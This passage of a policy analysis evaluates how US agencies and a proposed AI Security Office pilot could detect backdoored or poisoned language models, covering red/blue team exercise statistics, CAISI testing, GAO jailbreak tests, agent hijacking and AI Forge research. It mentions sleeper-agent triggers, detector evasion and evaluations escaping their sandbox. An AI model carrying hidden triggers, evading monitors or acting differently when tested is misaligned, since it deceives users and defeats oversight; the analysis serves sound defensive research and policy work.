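For one copy, the blue team might report on day 23 that a certain phrase makes the model use the names of invented fish. It would attach the results of testing the model with the phrase, without it and with similar phrases, and of running the same tests on the original model. It would then use the company's provenance records to identify the batch of data that contained the phrase, and recommend that the company withdraw the batch and retrain from an earlier version. For another copy, it might report only that a group of weights looks unusual and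 that it has found no trigger.

After three rounds, the referee opens the files and compares the results:

| Round | Red team's advantages | Attempts prevented | Markers found | Markers missed | Clean copies flagged | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can edit the data and knows how the filter works | 5 of 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 of 20 | 5 weeks |
| 2 | Can edit the data | 11 of 25 | 10 | 4 | 2 of 20 | 4 weeks |
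| 3 | Can only supply one contractor's share of the data | 21 of 25 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 20 | 3 weeks |

The blue team's detection rate rises only from 60% to 75%, but the share of all attempts that end in a missed marker falls from 32% to 4%, mostly because more attempts fail to produce a working marker. A company that looked only at the detection rate would therefore underestimate the value of its access controls and filters.

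The fall from eight missed markers to four could be due to chance. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.32, so the exercise provides little evidence that secrecy about the filter helped. The evidence is stronger for the fall from eight to one, which has a p-value of about 0.02. Both calculations assume that the 25 attempts are independent. If the red team used the same method every time, the attempts would amount to far fewer than 25 separate tests.

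The false-alarm rate in round one is 15%, but with only 20 clean copies the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. Even if 15% is correct, false alarms would far outnumber real detections wherever backdoors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a blue team would have to examine 59 clean copies without a false alarm.

The cost per marker found can also mislead. If each copy costs $22,500 to examine, round one costs $900,000, or $75,000 per marker found. In round three, the cost per marker rises to $180,000 because the red team left fewer markers to find, not because the blue team became less efficient. The cost of examining each copy is the better figure for a company planning its budget.

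The company then changes its defences, and the teams test the changes in another round with new markers. If they reused the old markers, a blue team could do well just by remembering them.

### Hazards and safeguards

Miyazono wants the red team to attempt "benign but detectable" poisoning of training data sources. If it did this on the public web, other developers could collect the poisoned pages, and the red team could not delete the copies. A harmless marker might then appear in models whose makers had not agreed to take part. The safest option is to put the poison in a private copy of a web archive. To test whether real web pages would get through collection and filtering, the red team could publish a few pages of harmless text with a unique code and no trigger or response for a model to learn. The company would check whether the pages reached its filtered dataset, then remove them before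 training. This test avoids creating a backdoor, but it cannot show whether one would survive the rest of the process.

The exercise could also spoil a costly training run. Banerjee and Aarne warn that if the developer could not remove poison introduced during pre-training, it might have to start training again, which they call "financially catastrophic". Replicas avoid this risk, provided no data or weights can pass from them into commercial systems. The company should record every poisoned file and, when the exercise ends, destroy the altered models or store them securely. Miyazono's plan carries more risk because he wants the red team to demonstrate data poisoning on released models. The team could do this safely on an isolated copy of a released model, but not on the version that customers use.

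A detailed report of a successful attack would help other attackers. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. Miyazono also plans to release declassified summaries of the teams' surveys of attack and defence methods. But secrecy can make it harder to learn from an exercise, as Eligible Receiver shows. Its red-team leader, Michael Sare, had to make a freedom-of-information request for documents about his own exercise, and more than 20 years later the government had still not released all of them. Abernethy had hoped the public could use the exercise as a case study. A reasonable compromise would be to give the full method only to people who can fix the weakness, and to publish the detection rates, false-alarm rates and type of access involved. Before anyone knows whether the results are embarrassing, the organisers should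 also set a date for reviewing what remains secret.

Finally, a test may reach real systems. The NSA's hackers did so deliberately, with legal approval, and technicians still needed weeks to restore the networks. In 2026, several AI evaluations reached systems outside the test. The risk is greater if the red team uses AI agents, since an agent may find a route the organisers did not expect. A written list of permitted targets is necessary but does not block access to other systems, so the replica also needs to be cut off from the internet and contain no working passwords for outside services. Someone outside both teams should be able to shut everything down.

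The infrastructure exercise cannot be isolated in this way, because its purpose is to test the company's real network. Its organisers would need written permission from the company and from any supplier whose systems the red team might enter. They would also need a small group who know about the exercise and can distinguish it from a real attack. NSA security officers questioned Marshall as a possible spy because his work on the 1997 exercise looked suspicious. The red team in that exercise also found foreign spies already inside some of the networks. If a red team found spies inside an AI company's network, both teams would have to stop, preserve the evidence and hand the matter to investigators.

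## What do governments already test for?

The US and British governments already test advanced AI models, sometimes before release. Their publicly described tests measure what a model could help somebody do, such as break into a network, and how easily a user can bypass its safeguards. They address backdoors mainly in research programmes, and in one instruction about foreign models.

### What CAISI tests

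The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work use the name CAISI.

The institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the institute has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

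NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. It adds that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement does not break down the evaluations or mention backdoors or data poisoning, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of them included a search for a hidden trigger. Microsoft came closest to suggesting such a search when it said that it and government scientists would test its systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviours", according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. That could include backdoors, but it could equally mean ordinary faults.

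Removing the safeguards makes sense for measuring abilities, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses. It works less well for finding backdoors, because the version CAISI tests may have different weights from the one the public gets. A backdoor from poisoned pre-training data would probably be in both versions. If an attacker poisoned the safety training data or swapped the weights file just before release, the backdoor might be only in the public version. To cover these cases, CAISI would have to test the exact file that the developer releases and check that its hash matches that of the file customers use.

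One example of an ability test is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed under a partnership with CAISI. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale has run about 30 leading models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate and the best about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

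That is a useful finding about safeguards, but a backdoored model could get the same score as a clean one, since 600 questions are very unlikely to include its trigger. Any fixed set of questions would have the same problem. It probably affects NIST's newer AI Technology Evaluation too, which grades models' performance using data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

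Governments have a reasonable case for testing abilities first. Reuters linked the May agreements to officials' alarm about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, which anyone with access could misuse. Nobody has yet confirmed that a state has planted a backdoor in a deployed language model. But an ability test cannot replace a backdoor test, and a company whose model has passed an ability test should not imply that the government has checked it for tampering.

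### Foreign models and hostile instructions

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House asked CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems, including for possible backdoors.

CAISI has tested models from DeepSeek, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises one result. Attackers could hijack agents based on DeepSeek's models more easily than those based on leading US models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. This kind of hijacking is prompt injection, and the summary does not mention a search for backdoors.

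CrowdStrike's experiment would be a natural addition, because it compared the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for different customers. CAISI could also examine the weights of DeepSeek's models, which are public, but it would have trouble comparing them with a trusted earlier version because the earlier versions also come from DeepSeek.

The competition in the title, run by the security firm Gray Swan, was also about hijacking. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute helped to analyse the data. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones.

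A government can therefore collect successful hijacking attacks and try them on the next model. A collection of known triggers would be much less useful, because a trigger normally works only on the model trained to respond to it. Two models might share a trigger if they had learned from the same poisoned pages.

### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI works with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which its predecessor set up in November 2024. The taskforce brings together the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Members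 were to develop new tests and hold joint red-teaming exercises. The announcement does not mention hidden behaviour or tampering with models.

The taskforce does have many of the people a backdoor exercise would need. The NSA supplied the hackers for Eligible Receiver 97, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories are members. The Pentagon's AI office, another member, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes will continue.

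### A small agency without a permanent head

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the November 2026 AP report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

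Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think the change could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry.

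A testing body's independence matters even more when it looks for backdoors than when it scores a model's chemistry ability. A model's secret loyalty could benefit an executive with political connections or, in principle, a government official. A testing body that reports to politicians would be poorly placed to investigate either.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a larger role in testing. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The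 order rules out compulsory licences for new models.

The order contains no provision on backdoors, data poisoning or outside audits. It mentions insider risk only in the conditions for protecting models that companies share with the government, so that part addresses leaks from the government, not tampering at the developer. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It does not settle whether the same computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted, a question Banerjee and Aarne raised.

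The threshold would also be a poor way to choose which models to check for backdoors. It is based on how good a model is at hacking, but the harm from a backdoor depends more on where people use the model. A modest coding model that many federal contractors rely on might fall below the threshold and still be an attractive target.

Thirty days may also be too short, since one entrant in the Jane Street contest needed about that long to find a single backdoor. The order promises the government "access" to a model but doesn't specify whether that includes the weights, an earlier version or the training data.

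The framework might fill in such details, but the White House had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The framework is not classified, although the benchmark and threshold are, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers had expected to see it. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that only a select group of companies will know the details. Much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

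The framework may therefore include a search for backdoors, although this would go beyond the cyber abilities that the order told agencies to measure. Some secrecy is sensible, because an attacker who knew which detectors the government used could design a backdoor to evade them. Publishing a list of the risks covered would reveal much less to attackers, and it would let a hospital or a contractor know whether a government-tested model had been checked for tampering.

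### Tests without the developer's help

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four public chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. They gave two of the chatbots a scenario about a bomb and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. It also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the companies.

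GAO tested the chatbots for jailbreaks and saw only their outputs. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* mentions more than 300 prompts that GAO discussed with one company, far too few to have much chance of including an unknown trigger.

One advantage of covert testing over CAISI's agreements is that the developer cannot prepare a special version for the government, so investigators test what customers get. An agency that suspected a particular trigger could also check for it covertly.

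### Outside audits under the September accord

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with Trump, who called for "tremendous self-policing". The AP story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the pact covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

An auditor of internal controls could check whether one person can change a dataset alone, or whether anyone verifies the signature on the weights. Such audits would make some backdoors harder to plant. The auditor would need different skills and much deeper access to look for a backdoor already in a model.

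AP reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' compliance, and that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. An auditor who depends on the company for access and fees has some reason not to insist on an expensive search that will probably find nothing.

### Research on backdoors

Some government research is specifically about backdoors. TrojAI looked for them, mostly in small models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped to run the experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Those experiments used models trained for the purpose, so they did not test any company's product. The institute also has a testing agreement with Microsoft, but Reuters says only that it is similar to the American one.

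The most relevant new US programme is AI Forge, from June 2026. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, runs it with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. The AI Action Plan had called for such a programme. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets out 15 problems for university teams. The guide draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

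One of these problems is how to build models that withstand data poisoning and backdoors. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that internet-scale training data is clean, so it wants methods that work even if some of the data is bad. These methods include behavioural tests sensitive enough to detect a backdoor when nobody can find the poisoned data, and ways to prove a limit on how much any suspect part of the data can affect the model.

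A simple scheme, which DARPA does not itself propose, shows why such a proof is difficult. A developer could divide the documents into k separate sets, train one model on each, and use whichever answer most of the models gave. Each poisoned document could then affect only one model. If the unaffected models all agreed, m poisoned documents could not change the answer as long as

$$k - m > m, \quad \text{or} \quad k > 2m$$

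To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need 501 models. Each would learn from about 0.2% of the data and would be far weaker than one model trained on all of it.

Another problem is provenance, including records of data and code that other AI systems produced. DARPA suggests signed files, reproducible training and "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of successive versions of a model. Diff testing could reveal a broad change, such as a new political bias, but it would probably miss a backdoor unless a test prompt contained the trigger.

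DARPA also wants to secure models that keep learning while in use, because it believes the military benefits outweigh the risks. An enemy could poison such a model slowly through the data it receives in the field. Signatures would help less here, for the same reason as during ordinary training. DARPA asks for ways to tell hostile data from a genuine change in conditions, and to remove the hostile data's effects without retraining the whole model.

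AI Forge could fill some of the gaps that TrojAI left. TrojAI did little work on agents or on models with more than seven billion weights, whereas AI Forge promises university researchers access to computing power and models at the scale of the leading companies. It also asks for tests that still work when an agent recognises it is being tested, and for ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. But AI Forge funds research and does not require anyone to use the resulting tools on a commercial model, and the guide does not assign that job to CAISI or any other agency.

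The table compares these bodies and programmes by the access they have and the part of the AI stack they examine.

| Body or programme | Access | Part of the AI stack | Are backdoors a stated target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, agreements with five US developers | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Finished model | Not mentioned in the May 2026 announcement |
| CAISI, assessments of foreign models | Public models such as DeepSeek's | Finished model and agents built on it | Yes, in the AI Action Plan; the published summary covers hijacking |
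| TRAINS taskforce | Takes part in CAISI's evaluations | Finished model | Not mentioned in its founding announcement |
| NSA and other agencies, June 2026 order | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Finished model's cyber abilities | Not in the order; the framework is unpublished |
| GAO | Public chatbots, without the companies' knowledge | Finished product and its safeguards | No |
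| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with Microsoft; models trained for research | Training data, in the 250-document study | Yes in research; not mentioned in reports of the Microsoft agreement |
| AI Forge | Large models and computing power for university teams | Data, training, provenance and deployed agents | Yes, as a research problem |

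## How would the proposed pilot programme be organised, and would it work?

No US agency is publicly responsible for finding backdoors in American companies' models. Miyazono proposes giving the job to a new AI Security Office, which would start with a $250 million pilot. In the 180 days he allows, the pilot could probably produce surveys, a break-in exercise and a laboratory demonstration of data poisoning, but it is very unlikely to show whether an outsider could poison a commercial model through public data. Its success criteria are also too vague for anyone to judge that it had failed.

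### The AI Security Office

Miyazono, founder of the non-profit research organisation Atlas Computing, published his plan in August 2025. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce would create the office by signing a memorandum of agreement and would choose its director. The director would hire programme managers, certify models and control a shared account from which the participating agencies could draw money. One deputy, on loan from DARPA, would choose and run the red and blue teams. The other, on loan from NIST, would deal with AI companies and the bodies that write technical standards.

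The Deputy Secretary of Defense would chair a three-member committee with the director of NIST and the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. The committee would meet every quarter and decide by majority vote whether the office could move money between projects or start new ones, but would leave daily management to the office's director. The Defense Department's inspector general could audit the office. Each year, the office would send a classified report on its results and budget to the armed services committees and the House committee on China, and an unclassified technical report to the science and commerce committees.

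Under the web version on IFP's site, the office would be limited to fewer than 200 full-time staff, and companies and other outside organisations would do about 80% of the work. It would have a Silicon Valley branch for researchers who cannot move to the East Coast.

The office would use other transaction agreements to hire these outsiders quickly. These are legally neither procurement contracts nor grants, so most federal purchasing rules do not apply, and the agency and the company can negotiate terms such as who owns the results. They suit start-ups that have never worked for the government and have no staff to handle its paperwork. But many of the usual accounting requirements do not apply automatically either, so the office would have to include its own accounting safeguards in each agreement.

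The director's power to certify models is hard to justify, since no test can prove that a model is not a sleeper agent. The office could reasonably certify that it had tested a particular model file with named methods, and publish those methods' error rates.

### Seven tasks in 180 days

Under Miyazono's proposal, the red team would survey known and theoretical ways to attack American AI systems, try to poison training data sources in a harmless but detectable way, and try to break into AI companies' systems, including those that store the weights and serve the models.

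The blue team would survey the available defences, try to detect and prevent the poisoning, and advise the companies on the security of their networks, buildings and staff. It would also forecast how civilian and military systems will use AI in the near future and what weaknesses this will create, partly through a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined crisis.

| Day | Administration | Work |
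|---|---|---|
| 0 | The two secretaries sign the agreement and nominate the director and deputies | Deputies draft calls for proposals |
| 30 | The departments allocate $250 million; the director and deputies take office | Office publishes the calls |
| 60 | Office makes 17 awards | Data poisoning begins; teams start preparing for a scheduled exercise and designing the tabletop exercise |
| 150 | None listed | Teams complete classified drafts of the surveys; the scheduled exercise takes place |
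| 180 | Committee reviews and renews the budget plan | Red team demonstrates data poisoning on released models; office publishes declassified summaries of the surveys |

The schedule for the first 60 days looks optimistic. The two departments would have a month to find $250 million, and agencies generally need Congress's approval to move large sums to a purpose it has not funded. Miyazono expects the Senate to confirm the director, and lets the deputies choose an interim one so that work can start sooner. But he also places the director in the Senior Executive Service, whose members do not need Senate confirmation, so it is unclear how the director would be appointed. The office would then have 30 days to receive proposals, compare them and negotiate 17 agreements. Other transaction agreements make this faster, but staff would still need time to read the proposals.

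The schedule also has no step for getting the AI companies' consent. The red team cannot lawfully break into their systems without it, and lawyers would have to settle which systems the team may attack, who pays for damage and who sees the results. These negotiations could easily take longer than hiring the teams. An office that started them on day 0 might still manage a break-in exercise on day 150.

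### What would the $250 million buy?

Two organisations would work on each of the seven tasks, with $10 million each. Three more awards of $15 million would pay for secure computing clusters and prototype data centres at SL4, the security level meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state agencies. In millions of dollars, this comes to

$$(7 \times 2 \times 10) + (3 \times 15) = 140 + 45 = 185$$

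That leaves $65 million without a stated purpose. If outsiders do 80% of the work and receive 80% of the money, their share is $200 million, or $15 million more than the listed awards. The remaining $50 million would pay for 200 staff for a year at $250,000 each, including overheads. The total is therefore plausible, although Miyazono does not say how long the money should last.

The division between the tasks is harder to defend. Every task gets $20 million, whether it involves training models or reviewing published work. The two surveys would cost $40 million, or 16% of the budget, as much as all the work on planting and detecting poisoned data, the subject of the pilot. Each $10 million award equals CAISI's entire annual appropriation. TrojAI's final report, published since the proposal appeared, already covers many of the detection methods the surveys would review. An office starting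 now could cut the surveys to a few million dollars and spend the difference on more models, more rounds and more clean copies to measure false alarms.

The awards for secure clusters may be too small for their purpose. Banerjee and Aarne think defences at SL4 still need research. A $15 million award could pay for a small prototype, but 120 days is very little time to design, build and test one.

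Hiring two organisations for each task has a real advantage, because it helps to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one red team finds *a* weaknesses in a company's network, another finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, the total would be about

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

With 30 weaknesses on one list, 20 on the other and 12 on both, the estimated total is 50. The teams have found 38 different ones between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss the ones that are hardest to find.

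### A slower rollout

Banerjee and Aarne would start the programme with one or two companies and add others over three years. They thank Miyazono for his feedback on their report, so their support for the idea is not entirely independent.

| | Miyazono | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | New office under Defense and Commerce | Homeland Security, Defense or the intelligence agencies |
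| First stage | 180-day schedule; "leading AI labs", number not given | One or two large companies that volunteer |
| Year two | Expansion if the pilot finds weaknesses and produces useful tools | Two or three more volunteers |
| Year three | Possible end of a three-year effort that also covers chips and suppliers | Possible compulsion for some developers |
| Budget | $250 million at first, then billions | No figure given |
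| Poisoning of pre-training data | Red team starts poisoning data sources on day 60 | Method still uncertain |

The slower rollout gives the organisers time to learn how to run one exercise before they run several at once. It would probably also make the industry look safer than it is, because the first companies to volunteer will likely be those that already trust their defences, and the programme would have tested only three to five companies by the end of year two.

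Making the programme compulsory in year three is meant to fix this. The requirement could apply to frontier developers whose federal contracts exceed a certain value, or to those that the government designates as critical infrastructure. A contract threshold would not require a licensing system, which the June 2026 executive order rules out, because the government can attach conditions to its own contracts. But it might miss an important case, in which a defence contractor's programmers use a coding model through an ordinary commercial subscription and the model's developer has no large federal contract of its own.

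According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord have already agreed to third-party evaluations. This could give either programme a starting point for negotiations, but letting an evaluator question a model is a much smaller concession than letting a red team alter its training data.

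### Could the red team poison a released model in 120 days?

The red team would poison data and demonstrate the result "on released models" between day 60 and day 180. Miyazono does not explain what that phrase means, and whether the team could complete the task depends on its meaning.

If the red team is allowed to download an open model and fine-tune it on poisoned examples, 120 days is more than enough. Researchers have done this many times, and Jane Street's public contest used altered versions of a model with 671 billion weights. The demonstration would impress officials who had never seen one, but it would add little to what researchers know.

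A more useful test would use an isolated copy of a company's own post-training system. The red team would have to get its examples past the company's real filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the company's real safety training. Post-training takes much less computing power than pre-training, so the test could fit into 120 days if the company had already agreed to it and built the copy. The test would not show how often an attacker could get that kind of access, which the break-in exercise would have to establish.

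Poisoning a commercial model through the public web would almost certainly take too long to meet a 120-day deadline. A crawler has to collect the red team's pages, and the developer then has to filter the data, pre-train and post-train the model, and test its safety before release. The pre-training data for Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, ended in December 2023, and Meta released the model about seven months later, in July 2024. Even if the red team had published its pages on the last possible day, it would have missed the deadline by about three months.

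Miyazono lists creating harmless sleeper-agent code words for "real frontier models" as a goal for the years after the pilot, which suggests that he may have the easier demonstration in mind for the pilot itself.

A red team under pressure to meet the deadline might also demonstrate prompt injection instead of a sleeper agent, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat planted text within hours. To rule this out, the organisers should disable the model's search tools and check that the behaviour appears only when the trigger is present.

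The simplest remedy would be for the pilot to test post-training data within 180 days and allow a year or more for pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne are right to treat pre-training as an unsolved problem, and a fixed deadline would more likely lead to a weaker demonstration than to a solution.

### What would count as failure?

Miyazono would judge the pilot by the "quality" of the surveys and the tabletop exercise, the "efficacy" of the data poisoning and the "value" of the scheduled exercise, but sets no threshold for any of them. The office can say that it has exposed a serious weakness and needs more money if the red team succeeds, or that the defences work and it should extend them to other companies if the red team fails. Under the schedule, the committee would also "renew" the budget plan on day 180, before anyone knows the results.

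Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes similar contests between red and blue teams, but with a much clearer test, in its agenda *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. The red team wins if it trains a model that escapes detection and then behaves badly in deployment. The agenda also proposes separate experiments for companies with stronger and weaker information security, because the blue team can do more when security is good.

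The organisers of the pilot could set a numerical threshold before the search began. Suppose the referee hides 20 working backdoors and the blue team passes if it finds at least 15. If its method finds each backdoor with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

A team whose method finds half of all such backdoors would pass about 2% of the time, while one whose method finds 80% would pass about 80% of the time. The threshold therefore separates a mediocre method from a good one fairly well, though it would fail a good team one time in five. The programme would also need a limit on false alarms, or the blue team could pass by flagging every model.

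A failed test would not necessarily mean the pilot had wasted its money. In its agenda, Forethought expects most of the value of such research at present to come from improving techniques through repeated attempts. The committee would therefore need a separate way to judge the programme as a whole. It might, for example, refuse to expand the programme unless the blue team did measurably better against new backdoors in a later round, or unless at least one company changed its defences because of the results.

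### Companies on both sides of the test

Miyazono lists safety teams from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible blue-team members, although the pilot is supposed to evaluate those companies. He suggests Microsoft's threat intelligence centre for the red team, but Microsoft also develops and sells AI models.

Some overlap is unavoidable and some is desirable, because a test of a company's defences has to include the people who normally defend it. The difficulty starts when the same company helps to choose the backdoors, search for them or score the results. If OpenAI's researchers examined a copy of Anthropic's model and its training records, they could also learn commercial secrets. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from sources independent of the systems they evaluate. By that standard, a developer could defend its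 own systems in the exercise but should not help to judge the outcome.

An organisation could do well as either attacker or defender, but it should not be both in the same exercise. This rule is hard to follow because independent experts are scarce. For example, Miyazono lists Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, as a possible defender, while Banerjee and Aarne list it as a possible attacker.

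Government participants can also have conflicts of interest. Miyazono suggests the NSA's AI Security Center for the red team, but the June 2026 order has since given the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as covered frontier models. A company might hesitate to show its weaknesses to an agency that also makes decisions about its products. A written rule against using the results in those decisions would help, though the company would have to trust the agency to follow it.

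### Are there really no known strategies?

Miyazono justifies the focus on sleeper agents partly by claiming that there are "no known strategies for detecting, preventing, or mitigating the attack". That claim was already too strong in August 2025. Anthropic had used simple probes the year before to detect sleeper agents it had trained itself, and four TrojAI teams had achieved perfect scores on a small set of language models. Microsoft's scanner has since found most of the fixed-response backdoors in its tests without being given the triggers.

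Banerjee and Aarne make a more careful claim, which fits the evidence much better. They write that methods which examine a model's internal workings can often find backdoors that ordinary prompting misses, but that attackers could design backdoors to evade these methods.

Miyazono's plan does not depend on the stronger claim. He asks the blue team to survey defences that researchers have already demonstrated, and describes TrojAI as working on exactly the right problem. Giving the blue team three months to prepare for an exercise would make little sense if no methods existed. Since some do, the pilot could begin by running the best of them on much larger models, with enough clean copies to measure false alarms. AI companies and outside researchers would benefit from those figures, whatever happened in the rest of the pilot.

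### A new office or a larger CAISI?

Miyazono argues that a new office is needed because AI companies are competing to build better models, and their best people are spread too thinly for each company to develop its own security tools. Non-profit groups have the motivation but not the money. TrojAI was too small and worked too far from the leading companies. He doubts that CAISI has the remit, resources or flexibility for broad security research. A new office could build one set of tools for everyone, combine the Defense Department's security expertise with Commerce's links to industry, and avoid some of the procedures that slow down existing agencies.

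CAISI has little money, no permanent head and, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in the AI policy publication Transformer, little influence. Transformer reports that the centre played only a peripheral part in the administration's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The companies' published safety documents for these models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair, since the documents may omit findings that CAISI shared privately. Still, an office that looks for backdoors needs developers to act on what it finds, and nobody is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

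A new office would have several of the same problems. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that federal salaries top out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay, and that hiring is slow. Miyazono's plan reduces this problem by giving most of the work to outsiders, but the office would still need staff who could tell a good detector from a bad one. It might also be easier to abolish than CAISI. Either secretary could presumably withdraw from a memorandum, and the White House has already shown it can remove the head of a testing body within days.

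The pilot could also duplicate existing work. When the June 2026 order gave security agencies a larger role in testing, some officials complained that it assigned a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI had been urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power. The same report notes that CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share its findings with the public, and that analysts doubted this would continue under security agencies. The proposed office would face the same pressure towards secrecy because the Deputy Secretary of Defense would chair its oversight committee, although Miyazono wants it to set a timetable for declassification in advance.

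In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), which had published Miyazono's proposal, issued a report on the risks of automating AI research. In it, IFP urged Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the White House to make it the government's main hub for AI expertise. CAISI would place staff inside AI companies and sign contracts with them for security work. IFP had earlier recommended that CAISI have a staff of 184, close to the limit for the AI Security Office. None of the report's 23 recommendations is for an AI Security Office. The report addresses a different problem from Miyazono's proposal and has different authors, so this is not quite a change of mind, but a CAISI with those powers could do much of what he wants.

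It would also be cheaper to begin with. The Institute for Progress separately estimated that a limited version of CAISI, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. The pilot's $250 million would pay for this version for more than nine years, or for the full $84 million version for about three. The comparison somewhat favours CAISI, since neither of its budgets includes prototype secure data centres or 14 awards of $10 million.

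Congress has shown some interest in enlarging the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, to establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it because nobody yet knew the right figure. A law would protect the centre better than a memorandum, but it would not stop a president from ignoring the centre's advice.

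Other proposals would put the research elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor and an outside organisation would run, as with Sandia and the other national laboratories. Its staff would not be on federal pay scales. Banerjee and Aarne would have research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA hire three programme managers, one each for detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts. To attract people who would not leave their jobs, the agencies could hire managers for one or two days a week and borrow researchers from AI companies for six to twelve months. The detection programme would build on TrojAI and use red and blue teams.

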